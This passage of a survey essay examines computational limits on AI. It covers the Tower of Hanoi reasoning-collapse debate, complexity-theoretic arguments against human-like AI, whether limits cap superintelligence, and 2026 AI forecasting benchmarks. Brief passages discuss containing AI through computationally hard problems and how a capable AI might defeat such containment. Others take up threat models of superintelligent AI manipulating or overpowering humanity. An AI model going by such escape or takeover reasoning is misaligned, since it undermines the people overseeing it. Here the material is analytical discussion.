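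Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving them 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

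### Replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment's design caused many of the failures. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model can't list the moves for more than 12 or 13 disks. Some outputs also ended early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

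Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result didn't depend on either. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40, far below the token limit. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues rejected the test that asked models to write programs because the standard solutions are probably in the models' training data.

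A later experiment, *Lost in Context* (2026), partly supports both sides. It separates failures on puzzles of up to 12 disks into those where the model stopped early and those where it lacked the ability. Stopping early accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. So Lawsen's explanation fits many of the failures in the models Apple tested, but not failures on long executions in general.

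### How small errors add up

A model using the right procedure can still fail if it occasionally makes a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi with five disks can be solved in 31 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has a 0.99^31, or 73%, chance of solving it. The chance falls to 8% with eight disks and about 0.003% with ten.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving the disks random labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the pattern fitted an accumulation of small random errors. When each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even a constant error rate per move produces an abrupt drop in accuracy. This undermines the common view that an abrupt drop shows a model isn't reasoning algorithmically. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) took that view in *Empirical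 Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, arguing that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. They had found abrupt drops on nine kinds of puzzle with models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy per step valuable. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900.

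Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps language models can carry out in one turn, using a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, then a sequence of words, and has to keep a running total of their numbers. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps, while its reasoning version R1 managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Models without written reasoning also made errors more often once the text contained earlier errors.

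### Long executions in 2026

Models that can run code now carry out hundreds of simple steps almost without error, but strong models can still fail at such tasks when they must do every step themselves. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. Each model received the first g terms of a random logical formula and 32 input-output examples. It had to cancel the effect of the known terms on each output and then identify the next term from 220 possibilities.

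| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The formulas were random, so the models couldn't have memorised the solutions, as they might have with the Tower of Hanoi. Cancelling the known terms only requires finding whether an odd or even number of them are true, which threshold circuits of fixed depth can do. A transformer could therefore in principle do this in one pass, without writing any steps, so the theoretical limit on a single pass can't explain the collapse.

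*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) attributes similar failures to a limit set by the transformer architecture. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On a permutation task, accuracy was 17–42% without tools and 76–94% with them. But GPT-5's 2,100 additions are hard to reconcile with a general limit near 31 steps, so the limit probably depends on the task.

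A much smaller model has also completed far more than 31 steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether the open model gpt-oss-120b could compute MD5, a function that scrambles data in 64 rounds. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four 32-bit numbers correctly from one call to the next. It got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs it finished, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no result, though some were aborted development runs. When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, it almost always failed.

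Newer models still have trouble with some long tasks, even when they write code. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs for three-dimensional scenes that unfold in stages. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it used Codex CLI, a tool that lets it run and revise its code. The task also requires the model to design a mechanism that works at every stage, so the scores don't measure step-by-step execution alone.

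Another way to prevent errors from accumulating is to give each step to a fresh copy of the model, with only the information needed for that step. *LEAD* (2026) studies this approach, which keeps earlier mistakes and irrelevant text out of the model's input. Several copies can also vote on each step. Suppose each copy is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes. Then a wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used both fresh copies and voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They gave the model the strategy, and it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

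## Does complexity theory show that human-like intelligence cannot be built?

The limits on language models depend on how the models work and how many steps they may take. Some researchers have made a much broader claim, that computational limits prevent anyone from building a machine with a human-like mind. The most rigorous attempt to prove this is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that creating such a machine by learning from data is computationally intractable.

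### Learning to act like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each data point pairs a situation s with something a person did in it, and the pairs come from a distribution D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, that chooses behaviours people might show.

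They set the standard very low. Suppose that in some situation people might respond in 4 of 1,000 possible ways, so that a random choice is human-like 0.4% of the time. The program only has to do slightly better than that on average. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s, the requirement is

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learning method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

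Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They also allow that it may run in polynomial time. They claim that nobody can find it in a feasible amount of time.

### The Ingenia theorem

The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver can draw samples, each consisting of n bits and a one-bit label, and must find out which of two cases it has been given. Either some efficient program of at most k bits always gets the label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

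A fast learning method for Dr. Ingenia's task would solve this problem too:

1. Treat the n bits as a situation and the label as the behaviour, set K = k, and run the learning method.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will probably find a program that beats chance in at least one of the runs. If none exists, no program within the length limit can pass the test. So no fast learning method exists if coin-tossing algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, an unproved assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, which is also unproved.

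Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like in casual tests but behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

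### Two meanings of D

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy found a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learning problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows D to be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method that learns from human data might fail on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 1 doesn't work.

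The proof requires a method to succeed on every such distribution, so it shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program can produce. Learning theorists have accepted this since the 1980s, and the codes that Kearns and Valiant used are one source of hard-to-learn patterns.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that no computer can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Nothing in the mathematics changes if we replace "human behaviour" with "image labels". Yet neural networks have been able to classify these photographs since 2012. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

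The proof does not depend on human thought being general, so one cannot answer by saying that recognising photographs is a narrow skill. The situations in the proof are arbitrary strings of bits and the behaviours are single bits, and van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

They also argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data. This doesn't follow, because Dr. Ingenia's task also requires success on every distribution, which makes it harder. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. If every clause has only two alternatives, a fast algorithm can solve the formula.

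The objection defeats the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim it does.

### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need an exact description of human behaviour, since nobody can translate a hard problem into a learning task that has no mathematical definition. Requiring only that the behaviour be easy to sample is far too weak, because it allows distributions in which people's most common utterances are strings of nonsense. Real behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

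Another approach would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. With pen and paper, people can in principle carry out any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages with a secret key. If the code is secure, no efficient learner could predict the encrypted messages. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easier if the data include the person's written working. If the data leave out both the working and the key, we learn nothing interesting about human intelligence from the learner's failure. Such cases also matter little under the original definition, which requires only that a program beat chance on average. A program that could hold an ordinary conversation but couldn't predict encrypted messages might easily meet it.

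The hardest obstacle is that learning methods have built-in biases, so they find some patterns much more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for instance, detect the same small features everywhere in an image, which suits natural photographs. At the extreme, a method could have a suitable program for human behaviour built in and print it without using any data. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists, so a fast method for this one target exists too, though nobody knows how to write it. NP-hardness applies to a whole family of targets and doesn't measure how hard it is for people to discover the right bias for one of them.

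### What the original authors have said since

Van Rooij and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to Guerzhoy, whose paper later appeared in the same journal as theirs. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing the objection about distributions, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. Even a valid proof of NP-hardness couldn't support this claim, because it wouldn't show how many steps are needed for situations of any particular size.

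Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on well-defined tasks, and deny only that this can extend to human behaviour in general. An AI system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not be a counterexample, because proving it doesn't require acting like a person.

They also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system that predicts what people do may not explain how people think, just as people used tables to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful with AI models, but it has no bearing on whether someone can build a human-like machine.

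The 2024 paper is also right that nobody has proved machine learning must eventually produce human-like AI, so claims that such AI is inevitable go beyond the mathematics. Guerzhoy agrees with this.

### Sorting the sceptical arguments

Other sceptics rarely state their claims mathematically, so it is hard to tell what would count against those claims. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts their arguments by the kind of obstacle they propose.

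| Proposed obstacle to human-level language | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No algorithm can produce it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems |
| Algorithms exist but may take too long | Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem |
| A fast program exists, but models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Language models can't represent the right program | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
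| Producing language as people do isn't a computation at all | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that text alone can't teach meaning |

The frame problem is how to work out which of one's beliefs a new event leaves unchanged. The "parrots" comparison likens language models to n-gram models, which choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, but this doesn't show that a transformer can't.

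Many of the arguments are about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, holds that human-level language requires a model of the world and that language models lack one. A large enough neural network can represent almost any such model, so Guerzhoy interprets LeCun's claim as doubt about whether training on text will find one.

Doubts of this kind can be tested. In 2020 Bender and Koller wrote that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals", and that they would argue the same of any system trained only on text. GPT-3 managed simple sums the same year.

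### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They claimed that the only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts their behaviour. In their view, nobody can build such a model, because the brain is a complex system and nobody can model complex systems accurately enough.

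They define a complex system as, among other things, one whose averages leave out important information and whose behaviour depends on much more than its last few states. Turbulence is a simple example they give. They also claim that no distribution of conversations could supply adequate training data, which is an argument about learning. Their main claim is closer to Penrose's, since they compare it to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem.

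In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that they offer no such proof. They show at most that existing mathematics can't model the brain completely, and then assume that no future mathematics could. They base that assumption partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic, which contradicts their view.

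Rapaport also rejects the demand for a perfect model. People misunderstand puns and cause car accidents, so a machine can make mistakes and still perform within the human range. It doesn't have to copy the brain's workings if it can produce similar behaviour in another way.

Landgrebe and Smith's best reply is that approximate models of complex systems "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to mean that complete models are impossible to build unless P = NP, but that confuses a limit on information with a limit on computation. Errors grow exponentially in weather forecasting because information is missing, and a proof that P = NP wouldn't supply the missing measurements. Such errors would prevent anyone from predicting what a particular person will say next month, but they wouldn't prevent a machine from talking like a person, just as a weather model can produce realistic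 storms long after it has stopped matching the real ones.

### What brains show

The human brain is a physical system that runs on about 20 watts. If computers can simulate physical processes without an exponential slowdown, as the extended Church-Turing thesis holds, then any lower bound that applies to every algorithm also applies to brains. No such bound could therefore make a task infeasible for computers if people perform it every day. Penrose avoids this conclusion by suggesting that the brain uses physical processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, but there is no particular reason to think it does.

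This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that human thinking takes too much computation. If solving the frame problem exactly takes too long, then people don't solve it exactly, and a machine wouldn't have to either. But the reply doesn't apply to the argument of van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that thinking may take little computation and claim only that the right program, like a secret key, is hard to find.

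Children are better evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' argument. They learn to behave in human-like ways within a few years, from limited experience. If the brain is a kind of computer, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then at least one feasible method can learn human behaviour. Children do have advantages over Dr. Ingenia, because they can act and see how others respond instead of only receiving samples, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. Noam Chomsky and colleagues have cited how quickly children learn language as evidence that people have an innate structure that language models lack.

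### What evolution may have found

The innate part might be short but extremely hard to find. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte. A blind search through every sequence of that length would take about 2^(6 billion) trials.

Evolution found a sequence that works. Guerzhoy argues from this that if producing beings with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he finds P = NP easier to believe.

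That choice leaves out the more plausible possibility that the general problem is hard but evolution faced an easy case of it. Evolution's task also differed from Dr. Ingenia's. It could keep whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, and didn't have to match existing behaviour, so its success doesn't show that learning from examples of human behaviour would work.

The existence of human intelligence doesn't show that evolution found it with little computation. Life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce people, with natural selection acting on enormous numbers of organisms at the same time. Success may also have been unlikely. Our existence doesn't rule that out, because anyone who wonders about it must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

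Engineers don't have to repeat this search from the beginning. They can study brains, choose learning methods with useful biases, and train on text written by people, whose brains evolution has already shaped. Nobody yet knows how much of evolution's search these methods can replace, and no theorem in complexity theory sets a minimum amount of computation for the rest.

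## Do these limits cap what an intelligence beyond the human level could achieve?

No superintelligence could do everything, because every lower bound that holds for all algorithms would apply to it too, and it could not measure the atmosphere perfectly either. Whether it could do far more than people depends on how close people already are to the limits.

Heninger and Johnson point out that a task can leave little room above human performance because it is too easy or because it is too hard. Noughts and crosses is so easy that people already play it perfectly. Other tasks may have a "low ceiling", meaning they are so hard that even unlimited intelligence would help very little.

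### The case for a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson's most important example is the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if this chaos magnifies tiny disturbances until they affect decisions, nobody can predict those decisions far ahead. A superintelligence would then find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't foresee how they would react. Heninger and Johnson don't claim to know whether the brain as a whole is chaotic, and they accept that there is ample room to outperform people at many other tasks.

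The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence made a more general argument in 2016, which Kaj Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* Every model of the world leaves something out, and the resulting errors accumulate as the model runs forward. Reducing them takes exponentially more computation. Forecasts that look too far ahead are useless, and since good decisions depend on forecasts, Lawrence concluded that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

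Pebblebed's essay argues from computational hardness instead. It claims that AI faces hard problems everywhere, as people do, and that anyone who wants to contain AI should rely on such problems, as cryptographers do. This looks less safe now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have found weaknesses in some current cryptography. If containment depends on an unproved assumption that a problem is hard, the AI it is meant to contain may be clever enough to solve the problem.

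Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, listed five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, laws and customs restrict what anyone can do, and the laws of physics can't be broken. He thought even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers. Yet he also expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, so it is possible to accept these limits and still expect AI to achieve a great deal.

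In a recorded conversation in November 2024, Stephen Wolfram discussed computational irreducibility with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity. If Wolfram's conjecture is right, even the most capable AI would often have to wait and see what a process does. Yudkowsky has long answered arguments from unpredictability with the example of chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict who will win. Similarly, an AI could reach its goal without anyone, including the AI, knowing every step in advance.

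Chaos alone doesn't show that a superintelligence could do little more than people can. People can't predict the chaotic systems around them, yet they have travelled to the Moon. One would also have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world.

Sotala offers some evidence that skill can matter a great deal in an unpredictable field. In a US forecasting contest that began in 2011, the best participants, known as superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Differences in skill between people were therefore enough to triple how far ahead they could usefully forecast.

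### What a thousandfold increase in computing buys

If a task takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length n, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a solver handle inputs only about 10 units longer, and a trillionfold increase only about 40 units longer.

| Steps needed | 1,000 times more computing | A million times more | A trillion times more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 32 times as long | 1,000 times as long | A million times as long |
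| n³ | 10 times as long | 100 times as long | 10,000 times as long |
| 2ⁿ | 10 units longer | 20 units longer | 40 units longer |

Ramez Naam and others have inferred from this kind of growth that superhuman AI would change the world only slowly. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks the inference into steps: most important tasks are in hard complexity classes, so the best solver can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals; slightly larger cases bring only slightly larger rewards; and those rewards have only small effects in the long run. Gwern disputes every step. The success of SAT solvers and protein-structure prediction counts against the first step, because most real cases aren't the worst ones and don't need exact answers.

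The table also covers only the effect of more hardware, and a better algorithm can help much more. With 2^60 steps, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables can handle 60 variables, while one that takes 1.3ⁿ steps can handle 158. The best practical algorithms for 3-SAT have made roughly this improvement. Only a lower bound can rule out further improvement of this kind, and nobody has proved one for most practical tasks.

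Even an additive gain can be large if the difference in speed is large enough. In a year, a person who checks one possibility per second gets through about 2^25 of them, while a machine that checks 10^18 per second gets through about 2^85. If each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possibilities, the person can search all combinations of 25 choices and the machine all combinations of 85, which is a large advantage even though both face the same exponential growth.

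Scott Aaronson, in a passage Gwern quotes, argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones evolution gave people, and wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly.

### Superhuman but imperfect: chess and Go

In chess, a small gain in search can become a large gain in results. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one half-move (one player's move) further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. The standard pruning method, which skips lines that can't affect the choice, reduces that factor to about 6 at best. With a thousand times more computing power, a program can therefore look only about four half-moves further ahead.

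In experiments that Ken Thompson published in 1982, his chess program Belle gained roughly 200 rating points for each extra half-move it looked ahead at the level of strong club players, though the gains shrank as it looked further. Four steps of 200 points each would add about 800 points. Under Elo, the standard rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score 99%.

For two players with ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score per game is

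1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. Gwern applies this to Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 and the 3358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Komodo's expected score is 94%. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Ratings from human and computer events aren't strictly comparable, but no human player has been competitive with the best programs for many years.

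DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Two years later, Tencent's program Fine Art gave the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, a two-stone head start and still won. It is therefore possible to play better than the best humans by a margin worth at least a couple of extra moves at the start of the game.

None of these programs has solved its game. In a 2016 online discussion with Gwern about his essay, the complexity theorist lazygraduatestudent used Go to explain what the lower bounds imply. Even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy probably couldn't work out who wins from a random position, and by how much. But an AI doesn't need to do this to beat people every time, because the task is hard for people too.

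A program that is far stronger than any person in typical games can still fail badly in unusual positions, because strength in typical games doesn't guarantee strength in the worst case. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without using a computer during play. He had learned a strategy that a second program found after researchers trained it to look for the first one's weaknesses.

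### Small advantages that add up

Gwern argues that many real activities resemble chess, where a player who chooses slightly better at every move nearly always wins. A shipping company that eliminates the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes gains a lot if its profit margin is only a few percent. Scientific output may depend on many factors multiplied together, and someone who is 5% better at each of 20 factors would achieve about 2.7 times as much.

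A small advantage matters more when it applies many times. A side with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent contests has about a 98% chance of winning most of them, but only a 51% chance of winning a single decisive contest. A slight edge in judgement therefore helps a trader who makes thousands of bets much more than it helps a government that decides once whether to go to war.

Gains also compound only if the leader can keep and reinvest them. Rivals may copy a successful method, regulators may intervene, or profitable opportunities may run out. So Gwern's argument shows that small differences in ability can have large consequences, but it doesn't show that they usually will.

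An AI can also achieve more than a person by running as many copies, even if no copy is more capable than a person. Producing a human Go champion takes more than 15 years of training and a search through millions of children, while anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program. A thousand copies that each match an expert can do a thousand times as much work as one expert, if the work can be split up.

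### Controlling what one can't predict

Gwern also argues that an agent can often change a problem it can't solve. He cites a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, a warehouse owner doesn't need robots that recognise their surroundings as well as people do, because the owner can put barcodes on the floor. A pendulum with a second pendulum hanging from its end swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

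Control can be much easier than prediction because it needs only a little new information at every step, whereas a long forecast needs extremely precise information at the start. The simple chaotic rule that doubles a number at every step shows the difference. If we measure the number once, to within 0.001, the error exceeds 1 after ten steps and the forecast is worthless. If we can measure it again at every step with the same instrument and nudge it by up to 0.01, the measurement error doubles to at most 0.002 before each correction, so we can keep the number within 0.002 of its intended path for as long as we like.

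Controlling a chaotic system, however, requires constant observation and intervention, and its behavior becomes chaotic again soon after either stops. Weather systems are so large that even a small nudge in the right place would require measurements nobody has. People can also notice attempts to steer them and resist.

lazygraduatestudent objected that some problems are hard without being unstable, so there is nothing to control. His example was two people who communicate through devices that can only edit text and encrypt it. Anyone who wants to read their messages has to break the code or get access to a device. Gwern replied that intelligence agencies do exactly that. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency often got around encryption by tapping cables and breaking into computers.

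Breaking a secure code may be infeasible for any intelligence, but this protects a secret only if there is no easier way to get it. Complexity theory can establish how hard the code is to break, but not whether someone has left an easier route open.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting world events is a better test than games of whether people are close to a ceiling, because forecasters lack much of the relevant information, while players have full information about the position. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, gave the extreme example that Hitler, Stalin and Mao could each have been conceived female, and nobody can work out what the 20th century would then have been like.

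In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the outcome depends on chance and that people are already close to the smallest possible error. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They considered chess an exception because speed matters so much in it.

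ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI notes, models can't have seen the answers in training. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

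The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would close it in November 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction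 markets, where people bet on future events.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a snapshot from 2024 isn't a live competitor, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. Second, forecasters can see the current market price and may copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

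### People against bots in 2026

Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid both weaknesses, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions at the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Each tournament compares a team of ten professionals with the ten best bots. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

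| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

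On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winner. The people who enter the cup, which is open to everyone, aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

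Some developers also report large profits from betting. One turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. These reports are weaker evidence than the tournament results, because developers who lost money are less likely to announce it.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the models were now close, though he works with a company that builds such systems (de Neufville, 2026).

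Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has matched trained people without clearly passing them. But it will keep holding only if the bots stop improving almost exactly at the level of the best people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, treats the results as the start of an era in which machines forecast better than anyone. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* replies that Alexander extrapolates the trend too quickly. The two tied tournaments so far aren't enough to be good evidence for a ceiling near the human level, but several more ties will be if models keep improving at other tasks.

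### How much better could a forecaster be?

A perfect record would have a Brier score of 0, but nobody can achieve this if some of the events depend partly on chance. If everything knowable today gives an event an 80% probability, even an ideal forecaster expects a score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares how well people forecast in different fields. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. Professionals on Metaculus score about 0.12, an improvement of 0.13. In a comparable analysis of sports, prediction markets score about 0.21, an improvement of only 0.04. On the Metaculus questions, a better forecaster could therefore gain at most another 0.12, minus whatever part of the remaining error is due to chance.

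The scores alone don't show whether errors come from chance or from missed evidence. If every question had one outcome with a probability of 86%, even an ideal forecaster would score 0.12, and no improvement would be possible. But people could also get that score by overlooking clues that would have settled many of the questions.

If two equally good forecasters often disagree, neither has reached the best possible accuracy, because averaging their forecasts would improve on both. If they give probabilities p and q, the Brier score of their average forecast is lower, and so better, than the average of their scores by (p − q)²/4, whatever the outcome. So if people and bots both score 0.12 and typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging their forecasts would lower the score to 0.11. If they hardly ever disagree, both may be close to the best possible accuracy, or both may be missing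 the same things.

AI that matched human forecasters' accuracy would have large effects even if no system could exceed it. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, Hindustan Times reports, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a company or government could buy thousands of forecasts on questions it would never have hired people to answer.

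The results also don't yet cover the questions that matter most for planning. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes tests from about a year earlier in which models did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Nobody has tested AI forecasts over decades, because the outcomes would take that long to arrive. Researchers are studying cause and effect by having models forecast games of Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

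Forecasters have been consistently bad at predicting AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year. OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September.

### Does it get harder to design better AI?

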